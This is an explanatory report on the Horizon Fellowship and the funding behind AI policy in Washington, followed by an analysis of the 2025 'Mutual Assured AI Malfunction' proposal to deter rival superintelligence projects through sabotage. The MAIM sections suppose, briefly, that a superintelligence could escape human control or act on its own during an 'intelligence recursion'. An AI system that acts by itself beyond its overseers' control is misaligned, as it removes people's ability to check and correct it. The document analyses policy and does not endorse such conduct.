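Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, got the idea for a fellowship while recruiting staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown in 2019. Many applicants understood AI but had never worked in policy, so hiring them was a risk. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. A fellowship removes most of the risk, because the employer gets a trained person for a year without paying their salary.

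Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reposts Horizon's call for its 2027 class, which sets out the steps.

1. Applicants answer written questions, give references, sit interviews and do a short paid work test. Applications closed on August 30, 2026, and Horizon plans to make most offers by the end of November.
2. From January to March, the new fellows train remotely and part-time, so they can keep their current jobs. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos, and spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.
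3. In April and May, fellows choose which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, but each office decides whether to make an offer.
4. Fellows usually start work in the summer, for six months if they are junior and twelve if they are not, and some stay for a second term. The host directs the work and Horizon pays for it.
5. When the fellowship ends, the fellow looks for a permanent job, sometimes in the same office.

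Junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks, earn $78,000 a year. Ordinary fellows earn $130,000, and senior fellows, a level Horizon added for 2027, earn $190,000 or more. Each fellow also gets $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development. An ordinary fellow costs Horizon $150,000 a year, not counting training or Horizon's own staff.

In 2023 the base salary was $105,000. Zwetsloot said then that he did not want pay high enough to attract people who would never accept a government salary. The base has since risen 24%, and a senior fellow earns more than a senator's $174,000. The higher pay may be necessary to recruit experienced engineers, but it means fellows take a larger pay cut if they move to a permanent government job.

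Horizon says it now has more than 100 fellows and alumni, and that over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. An older evaluation for donors, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, counted more than 50 fellows and found that everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service. Neither figure shows how many alumni work in government rather than at think tanks, or how many would have found these jobs without Horizon's help. A program that selects people who want policy careers should expect most of them to work in policy afterward.

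Horizon also runs a Career Accelerator for people who don't need a placement. The La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) lists as examples professionals who need a few months of support between jobs and professors who want to work with a Washington organization alongside their research. A separate Rapid Response Fellowship places people with policy experience in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

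TechCongress has placed technologists with members and committees of Congress since 2016, but it does not send them to agencies or think tanks. Open Philanthropy has helped fund fellowships at RAND. RAND's fellows do research there, so their work normally reaches officials through RAND's papers and briefings. A Horizon fellow in a Senate office may instead draft questions for a hearing or comment on a bill, and outsiders will rarely know what the fellow wrote.

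The rules that allow outside groups to pay people working in government differ between federal agencies and Congress. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, agencies can borrow people from universities and nonprofits, which may keep paying them. The House and Senate take outside fellows mainly under their own ethics rules, although news reports often cite the act for those placements too.

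### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple also fund grants through another foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement's members often rank an AI catastrophe among the worst threats to humanity.

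The largest known sum went to CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts it at $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding at the time. The RAND figure below comes from a 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, from Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. The IFP figure comes from a 2022 listing on the Effective Altruism Forum.

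| Recipient | Reported support | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSET | $97 million | 2019–2021 |
| RAND | $16 million for work on risks from advanced AI | 2023 |
| Horizon | Almost $3 million for the first class of fellows | 2022 |
| Horizon | $11.8 million through Good Ventures | 2023 |
| IFP | $1.6 million | By 2022 |

The rows cover different years and leave out CNAS and later grants, so they don't reliably show who has received the most overall. They do show that one couple's fortune supported a research center, a government contractor, a think tank that wants faster construction and a supplier of congressional staff. These groups disagree about many things, including how much a lead over China matters.

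Horizon has other donors, but they are hard to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from eleven funders between 2022 and 2024. That would pay for about 200 years of work by ordinary fellows at Horizon's current rates. Good Ventures gave 39% of the money. Another 47% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hold money for donors who recommend where it should go. Those donors might be Moskovitz and Tuna, or people with no interest in AI safety.

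### Politico's reports on the fellows and on RAND

In October 2023 Congress was deciding how to regulate AI, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was holding private forums with technology executives. Politico reported that month that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the findings for Fortune. The three senators helping Schumer on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a licensing system for AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

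Where the fellows worked and who paid them are matters of fact. Politico also claimed that they belonged to a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks, which critics feared would distract Congress from rules that would bind technology companies immediately. Politico inferred this larger claim from the funder's priorities. Blumenthal's licensing plan fits it badly, because a license would have bound the leading companies immediately. Critics of licensing worried instead that it would protect large companies from small competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had himself asked the Senate that May to require licenses.

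Lazzaro went further and wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. The public knew little about the arrangement before Politico described it. But "covertly" implies that somebody was hiding it, and by June 2024 Cruz's staff could cite a page on Horizon's website that introduced its fellows.

Zwetsloot answered the criticism a month after Politico's report. He said that Horizon took no policy positions, that it had run independently of Open Philanthropy from the beginning, and that fellows and their hosts chose what to work on. Horizon also refuses money from donors who seem to want the fellowship to produce particular policies. When asked about fellows from AI companies, he said some former employees were quite critical of the companies because of what they had seen there.

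Other safety groups arrived in Washington at the same time. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported for Semafor that several wealthy AI think tanks had appeared within months, that most had links to effective altruism, and that some wanted to limit the development of advanced models. These groups were at least open about their aims, which made them easier to argue with than a network of staff members.

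#### RAND and the executive order

In December 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key role in President Biden's October 30 executive order on AI. Section 4 of the order relied on the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests.

The evidence is stronger for RAND than for the fellows. Shortly before the order came out, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected from the White House the following week. According to Cruz's summary of the Politico report, a senior information scientist and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

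Both descriptions could be true, since an initial recommendation can take the form of draft text. Only the drafts would show how much of the final wording was RAND's. Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, six weeks before Biden signed the order. The match suggests influence, but is weaker evidence than the drafts would be, because other people were asking for similar rules and leading companies had already promised the White House in July that they would test their models.

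It is also normal for RAND to help the government write policy, which is much of what the government pays it to do. Politico asked whether private donors had influenced that help. Open Philanthropy gave RAND money to work on risks from advanced AI, and RAND then recommended rules about those risks. Matheny had worried about them long before the grants, so he might well have given the same advice without the money. But the grants let him hire more people to develop it.

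Cruz saw a more commercial motive, arguing that the order protected established AI companies. He pointed out that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. That seat did tie Matheny to a company that the order regulated. But Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", and much of his letter was about the censorship of social media. He objected that Biden was regulating too much. Neither he nor Politico accused RAND of starting an arms race, and reporting rules for American laboratories would, if anything, slow one slightly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

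### Extinction risk or chip controls?

The fellows' work that Zwetsloot described in 2023 does not look much like a campaign about either subject. One fellow had helped run the health department's program of free Covid-19 tests and masks. Others had studied how to audit AI tools for fairness, technology infrastructure in Africa, and biotechnology research in Russia. Horizon chose these examples while it was under attack, so they show that fellows did varied work but not how common each kind was.

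Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quoted two of Horizon's own profiles of fellows who worked on chip controls. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls". The other, at the Commerce Department bureau that writes and enforces the controls, studied whether they could reduce dangers that combine AI and biology. Both received offers to continue in government. The second profile gives a reason for the controls that has little to do with beating China, since a terrorist with a powerful model would be dangerous whichever country was ahead.

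The Washington Examiner also points to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had a Horizon fellow in his office. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. While the fellow was there, Banks's office and Elizabeth Warren's also drafted letters questioning Nvidia's relationship with China. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

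This suggests the fellow had some influence, but Banks was already a hawk on China and would probably have supported some limit on chip sales anyway. He may have chosen a fellow who knew about chips because he already wanted to restrict exports. The fellow might still have greatly influenced the bill's details. Drafters have to specify which chips are covered and how long a seller must wait for an American buyer, and few congressional offices have anyone who can answer such questions.

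Horizon's fellows had little chance to influence the original chip controls. The first class had only recently finished its year when Zwetsloot spoke in November 2023, so its members had barely settled into their jobs when the controls came out in October 2022. CSET is more likely to have influenced them, because some of its former staff were already in the White House.

No one has published a count of what Horizon's fellows have worked on. A useful count would cover every fellow, including those whose work no profile describes, and would compare their offices with similar offices that had no fellow. The sample would still be small, since the Washington Examiner counted placements in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and one unusually active senator could change the result.

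The two accusations may also describe the same people, since someone who fears losing control of AI may support chip controls to gain time for safety work. A colleague who worries about the Chinese military could help write the same amendment without agreeing about AGI. The fellows' known work supports denying chips to China, but no fellow argues in the published examples that China is racing to AGI or that getting there first would be decisive.

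### What the funders could gain

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects to the arrangement regardless of the fellows' views. He says the AI industry is "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write rules for itself, which he calls a conflict of interest. Horizon replies that the host directs the fellow's work and that Horizon does not screen applicants for ideology.

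Stretton's description is too simple because Open Philanthropy is not an AI company, but its main donor, Moskovitz, did have money in the industry. He was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. His stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Open Philanthropy had also committed $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then still a nonprofit. Anthropic supports chip controls and would probably benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

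The order of events counts against profit as the main motive. Open Philanthropy began funding CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic raised its first money, and was concerned about AI catastrophes even earlier. But a sincere donor can still have a conflict of interest, and people easily believe that a policy is good for the world when it is also good for their investments.

Money can also influence policy without anyone giving instructions. Horizon chooses its fellows from those who apply, and people who already think advanced AI is important are the most likely to apply. It seeks some applicants among effective altruists, since the movement's website carried the announcement of the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, but it also advertises on ordinary university careers pages, such as one at Rutgers. If most applicants share a worry about AI, Congress will hear more about that worry even if Horizon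 is neutral at every later stage. An anonymous source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views. That is weak evidence, but some fellows have also published essays against the apocalyptic arguments, and these are harder to dismiss.

A senator who dislikes a fellow's views can choose another applicant or ignore the fellow's memos. Small offices are more vulnerable to one-sided advice because they may have nobody else who knows enough about AI to notice it. Without a fellow, though, they would often get their advice from a lobbyist. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro, about 23 times what Open Philanthropy spent on Horizon's first class.

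Outside funding of government salaries also predates AI safety donors. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes a Politico report that Eric Schmidt's philanthropy had indirectly paid people working in the White House science office, including the official who became its chief of staff. If Open Philanthropy bought influence by paying salaries, then presumably so did Schmidt, whose own project, SCSP, argued much more openly for competing with China.

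### Innovation and security

Horizon now presents AI policy largely as a matter of innovation and national security. In August 2026 it held a three-day workshop in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank that also runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Harvard University's announcement, *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop*, lists topics including research funding, military uses of AI, cybersecurity, jobs, free speech, the protection of children online, and "global technological competition, export controls, and China's AI ecosystem". It does not list loss of control, though the organizers say the list is incomplete, and a session on national security could easily cover it.

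Part of the explanation is surely political. A placement program needs offices that will take its fellows, and Republicans have controlled the White House and both houses of Congress since January 2025. In many Republican offices, an applicant who talks about Chinese chips will have a better chance than one who talks about human extinction. Working with a conservative partner also helps Horizon answer the charge that it serves one side.

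But the change is smaller than the new vocabulary suggests. At CSET, Zwetsloot's team had studied how to find the scientists and engineers needed "for the U.S. to lead in A.I.", so competition was part of his work before Horizon existed. Fellows have also gone to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which focuses on competition with China. Such placements help the host do what it already wants to do. A committee that believes in a race gets better-informed staff to pursue it, though they may also tell it when a claim about Chinese AI is wrong.

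In 2023 critics complained that AI safety donors were distracting Congress with science fiction. By April 2026 the Washington Examiner was using government records to argue that people with ties to those donors had pushed for policies Anthropic wanted, especially chip controls. Its main example was Ben Buchanan, who had moved from Georgetown's CSET to the Biden White House. The university kept paying his salary, but the records also show that the federal government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his work, which weakens the comparison with a Horizon fellow. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and he noted that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

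Cruz had made a similar argument about funders in 2024, when he wrote to federal agencies about AI fellows. But Founders Pledge also quotes him saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI, which supports the case for the fellowships. Many offices seem to agree with him about that, and the criticism has not kept Horizon's people out of conservative institutions. Participants in its 2025 workshop, which had 42 places, now work at or with the White House science office, the Heritage Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

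## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the 2025 proposal to deter rival superintelligence projects

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which the United States and China each expect the other to sabotage any project that looks likely to produce superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced it on March 5, 2025, in the paper "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. Schmidt chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and also works for the Pentagon. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

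In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, traces the idea of threatening data centers to its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote in Time in 2023 that countries which had agreed to stop frontier AI development should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky wanted force to back up a treaty, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the threat could come before one, because governments would sabotage a dangerous rival out of self-interest.

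### Three strategies the paper rejects

The paper considers three other ways of handling advanced AI. The first is to impose no restraint. The US government would require no safety tests, companies could sell chips to any buyer, and developers would publish their most capable models for anyone to download. Terrorists would then have the same help with biological weapons and cyberattacks as everybody else. Few people in Washington wanted all of this.

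Under a voluntary moratorium, the leading countries would promise to stop once tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, such as advanced hacking. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that armed forces want exactly those abilities and that, without inspections, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. These are good reasons to distrust an unenforced promise, but weaker reasons to reject a halt with inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stopping dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available.

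The third strategy is a national project that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence, and the paper criticizes the USCC's request for a Manhattan Project of this kind. It describes the government gathering chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, in a desert compound that satellites could easily find and missiles could reach. It argues that China would not wait to learn whether the project ended in American supremacy or in a system nobody could control, so a project meant to make the United States safe would provoke a confrontation.

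The paper's image of a desert compound is a little unfair to the USCC commissioners, who expected existing companies to do the work under contract. But its objection applies equally to a contractor's data center in Texas, because the declared aim of reaching superintelligence first is what would alarm China. The paper also clashed with the new administration's language. That same month, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025).

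### Schmidt's two positions

In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), chaired by Eric Schmidt, called for "moonshot" programs to secure American "domination" in AGI. In March Schmidt co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", which warned that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage by rival states.

The two documents agree on more than this suggests. SCSP had also asked for options to attack AI systems that an adversary had turned into weapons, and both documents call for the armed forces to use AI more. SCSP left open whether the government would build AGI or buy it, and a plan to buy commercial models for the Pentagon would probably not alarm Beijing much. Their aims are harder to reconcile, since the paper predicts that China would risk a great deal to prevent the dominance that SCSP promised.

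SCSP issued the memo as an organization, so Schmidt may not have agreed with every line, but he remained in charge of the group. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, described him as its cofounder and chair that June, when SCSP held an AI expo at a Washington convention center with drones, technology executives and uniformed officers. Within the same ten weeks, an official could have found Schmidt's authority behind arguments both for and against a Manhattan Project.

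### The deterrence argument

The argument for MAIM has five steps, and a critic who can break any one of them has an answer to the whole.

#### A rival's superintelligence threatens survival either way

If the United States builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, it might invent weapons faster than China could answer them, and perhaps find a way around China's nuclear forces. China's leaders therefore have a reason to stop the project. They have a reason even if they trust American intentions, because the United States could lose control of the superintelligence, which would put China in as much danger as everyone else.

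Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the paper's critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Adam Khoja works at the Center for AI Safety, which funds AI Frontiers, the magazine that published the reply. He and Hendrycks think both dangers are greatest during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. A lead of a few months might then grow into an enormous gap, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast, and people would have little chance to check what the systems were designing.

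Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, doubted in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that such a gap would open. They argued that China was only about six months behind and had kept up fairly well, could probably steal an American model, and could protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back. LawAI, a group that studies AI and the law, argues that the stakes of the race depend entirely on whether nuclear deterrence survives AGI. If it does, the winner will not rule the world, and if it doesn't, everyone is in danger whoever wins. The first claim is a problem for MAIM, but the second is close to the MAIM paper's own argument.

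Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a six-month gap today is a poor guide to the gap during a recursion. They quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who both expect AI to speed up AI research, and argued that no government could base its security on the hope that the companies were wrong. This is a fair reason for governments to prepare, but the political scientist Erica Lonergan was not persuaded. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), she used MAIM as her example of technologists' hype about AI and deterrence.

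Deterrence depends more on what Chinese leaders believe than on who is right, and the evidence about their beliefs isn't encouraging for MAIM. Beijing's published plans are mostly about adopting AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney noted that more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, asked why neither country was already threatening to sabotage the other's projects. The simplest answer is that neither takes the first step of the argument seriously enough yet. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services need little reason to spy on AI companies and that cyber commands routinely prepare attacks. They are probably right, but attack plans don't deter a rival if no leader intends to use them.

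However, the argument does not depend on China racing, which is the fourth premise of the race framing and the one with the weakest evidence. It works if China only watches, fears what it sees and can interfere.

#### Rivals can see the project coming

Frontier AI needs enormous data centers that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Security at AI companies is poor, so foreign spies can probably learn much of what they are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja think this gives a rival enough warning to act.

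In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests. A satellite can show that a data center exists, but not whether the computers inside are serving customers or designing AI to replace them. Abecassis adds that even the developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A model also keeps improving after training, as people find better ways to use it. A foreign government would have to judge all this from stolen documents and intercepted conversations.

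China would also need a red line at which it would act. Hendrycks suggested fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs, which he expected to last for months and be noticeable. Abecassis replied that recursive self-improvement might move too fast to identify and stop, and that waiting for it leaves almost no margin for error. Progress could also come in "salami slices", with AI systems doing slightly more of a laboratory's research each month, so China may never see a clear point at which to attack.

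Hendrycks and Khoja answered that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence. They also argued that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Delaney gives a similar example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that no NATO country would ever do so.

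These examples show that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness, but a blackout or a jet in Polish airspace is obvious once it happens, even if nobody defined the line beforehand. An automated research program might cross the line without China knowing, or China might attack a program that had not crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, agreeing that "AGI" would be useless as a threshold.

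Inspections would help, and the paper suggests that a state could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. The reply is that states would start with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. That could work if espionage is good enough to make the first threats believable.

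Delaney also points out a problem with timing. China may find out too late if AI improves very fast, but if it improves slowly, no country gets far enough ahead to be worth attacking. MAIM works best if AI advances over months or a few years, which is the pace Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

#### Rivals can disable the project

The paper arranges possible attacks in an escalation ladder that starts with covert sabotage and moves up to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts at the bottom gives its rival a chance to back down and learns whether the milder measures work.

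Abecassis doubts that the lower rungs would do more than delay a project, because a developer can restore a saved copy of its model and replace damaged machines. He cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. It is famous as a success, but it probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. He had also taken part in exercises in which players representing the two governments sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but kept going. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

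Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), expected the proposal's more escalatory steps to fail as well. They published their critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, eight days after the proposal came out. In Mazarr's later summary of the argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Repeated attempts could make China more likely to stop an American project. Suppose, using invented numbers rather than estimates from the paper, that China has a 50% chance of detecting the project and, if it does, a 60% chance of stopping it. The project then has a 30% chance of being stopped (0.5 × 0.6) and a 70% chance of surviving. If China has three independent chances to detect and stop it, the project has only about a 34% chance of surviving all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

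Three real chances would probably not be independent, because if the Americans have hidden the project well, China may miss it every time. Suppose China has a 50% chance of finding the project at the start and otherwise never finds it. If China finds it, it gets three attempts to stop it, each with a 60% chance of success. The project goes undetected half the time and survives all three attempts another 3% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so it survives 53% of the time overall. Further attacks could not bring that below 50%, so good intelligence would help China more than additional ways to attack.

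Whether a delay is enough depends on what China fears. If it fears American dominance, a six-month delay could erase the entire American lead. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article made the related point that stealing a model is arguably also a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap. If China fears an uncontrollable superintelligence, a delay helps only if someone uses the time to solve that problem.

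#### No state can shield the project at a bearable cost

A government could try to protect its project by burying data centers or spreading training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take so much time and money that the project would lose ground to its competitors. They also note that powerful states could block the fragile supply chain for the best AI hardware for months or years.

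This is hard to reconcile with the first step of the argument. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, a government should be willing to do almost anything to protect it. Delaney argues more modestly, and more convincingly, that even if the United States could protect its data centers, doing so would slow it down, and China might catch up in the meantime.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider MAIM better than racing because mutual deterrence slows both sides down. They warn, though, that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on each side's willingness to attack the other with missiles.

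Under MAIM, the United States would therefore have to stay somewhat vulnerable. Delaney lists measures for people who want MAIM to work, including forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see into American projects and disable them without missiles. The Institute for Progress had published an essay calling for a sprint to that level. Senators seem very unlikely to vote to leave American laboratories open to Chinese intelligence. The same weakness could also let in criminals, although they are much easier to keep out than a major intelligence service.

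#### So no state dares to try

According to the proposal, a government that expects sabotage will not start a bid for superintelligence. Rehman and colleagues found a gap in this reasoning, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a country loses its program whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it might as well go ahead and hope that the attack fails.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that a leader values dominance at 10 and a ruined project at −2. With a 34% chance of survival, going ahead is worth about 2.1 on average (0.34 × 10 − 0.66 × 2), so the threat doesn't deter. Going ahead stops being worthwhile once the chance of survival falls below one in six, which takes six independent sabotage attempts. A more cautious leader would give up sooner, and one who thought the rival was about to dominate the world would hold out longer.

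To make the consequences worse for a rival, a state could threaten things other than its AI project. Abecassis uses deterrence theory's standard distinction between denial, which convinces a rival that its action will fail, and punishment, which threatens to make it regret even a success. He thinks sabotage alone is too weak for denial, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

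Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government that refuses to stop. If China directs its threats at the riskiest methods, such as recursive AI self-improvement, the United States has a reason to choose safer ones. Spending on data center protection leaves less money for research. A country that hardens its project and refuses all talks also reveals its intentions. This is a reasonable defense of using threats to slow a rival, but it is a weaker claim than that threats would deter every state from trying to build superintelligence.

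The would-be attacker may also back down. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China might rather live with American superintelligence than take that risk. The United States could encourage this by protecting its laboratories, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

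In his December article Delaney tried to put numbers on the argument. He uses the case in which the United States leads.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, it attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | about 60% |
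| All three | about 25% |

He describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI by at least six months. But by his own definitions, the first two claims are enough for a six-month delay, and his estimates put the chance that both are true at 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way, which would make MAIM a form of deterrence rather than just a series of attacks. The difference, about 17%, is the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States carries on. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that anyone who takes MAIM seriously should also worry about it going wrong.

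### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and Khoja believe the pressure to sabotage rivals will exist whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They say critics blame the proposal for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Russia, for instance, has a weak AI industry and might start a preventive war if it could not steal or disrupt the leading models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise suggests that threats of sabotage may be the default, and that they would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects and disable them.

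The paper proposes several measures to make the standoff safer:

- Governments would explain in advance which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond, so that a small attack did not look like the start of a war.
- They would build large data centers far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They would avoid hardening those data centers in ways that a rival could take as preparation for a sprint.
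- In time they would add inspections, with AI systems to help carry them out, and ways to verify where chips are.

An AI inspector might be able to report whether a data center had broken a rule without revealing anything else about it. If both sides trusted the inspector, this would ease the problem Vaynman and Volpe described in their RAND essay, that inspectors learn too many secrets.

The paper combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The government would track advanced chips much as it tracks nuclear material, companies would guard their models against theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. To stay competitive, the United States would make more of its own chips, in case China attacks Taiwan, and buy more drones and other military AI.

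The paper's proposals for deterrence and chip controls partly conflict. By the paper's reasoning, China has the most reason to sabotage American projects when it is far behind, and chip controls that limit Chinese companies' compute widen the gap. Controls aimed only at smugglers and terrorists would avoid this, but American export rules mainly target China.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

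The name MAIM recalls MAD, the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence work, and they think MAIM lacks most of them.

| What nuclear deterrence relies on | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM | Answer from Hendrycks and Khoja |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clear line, the launch of a weapon | AI progress is gradual | Vague lines can deter, and talks can sharpen them |
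| Warning of an attack | A rival may hide its work or its model's abilities | Large data centers are hard to hide, and security is lax |
| Knowing who attacked | An attacker could disguise itself | The risk of sabotage deters whoever carries it out |
| Weapons that survive a first strike | Unclear | Unnecessary, since the sabotage comes first |
| A response that almost surely works | Projects can move or start again | States can escalate step by step |
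| Weapons that don't act by themselves | An AI system might | This is a reason to stop the project |
| Both sides understand the situation | Not yet | MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that several of these objections rest on the wrong standard, since MAD is a threat to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM is a threat to act before a rival finishes its AI project. But that difference could also make MAIM more dangerous. A president who is unsure what is happening can wait under MAD, because the country's submarines could still retaliate later, whereas waiting under MAIM may mean losing the chance to act. Mazarr says the proposal "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

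*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists precedents for preventive sabotage: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage against North Korea. But Germany was already at war with the attackers, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea went on to build an arsenal anyway. None of these cases shows what happens when one large nuclear power damages another's most valuable industry.

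*The Jackpot Jinx*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in calling MAIM "demonstrably false". It argues that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. But in the example with invented numbers, holding back is better than going ahead only if sabotage is likely enough to work. MAIM can therefore have a stable outcome, but a government that misjudges its chances of surviving sabotage will make the wrong choice, and those chances are very hard to estimate.

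### The debate in 2026

Mazarr returned to the subject in early 2026 with an alternative he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". In the 2025 critique, he had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near paranoia. He now argues that the situation MAIM is meant to handle will probably never arise. He expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too complicated for greater intelligence to bring quick gains. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the other.

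Under his plan, the two governments would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also collect much better intelligence on AI progress abroad, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure and society harder to disrupt.

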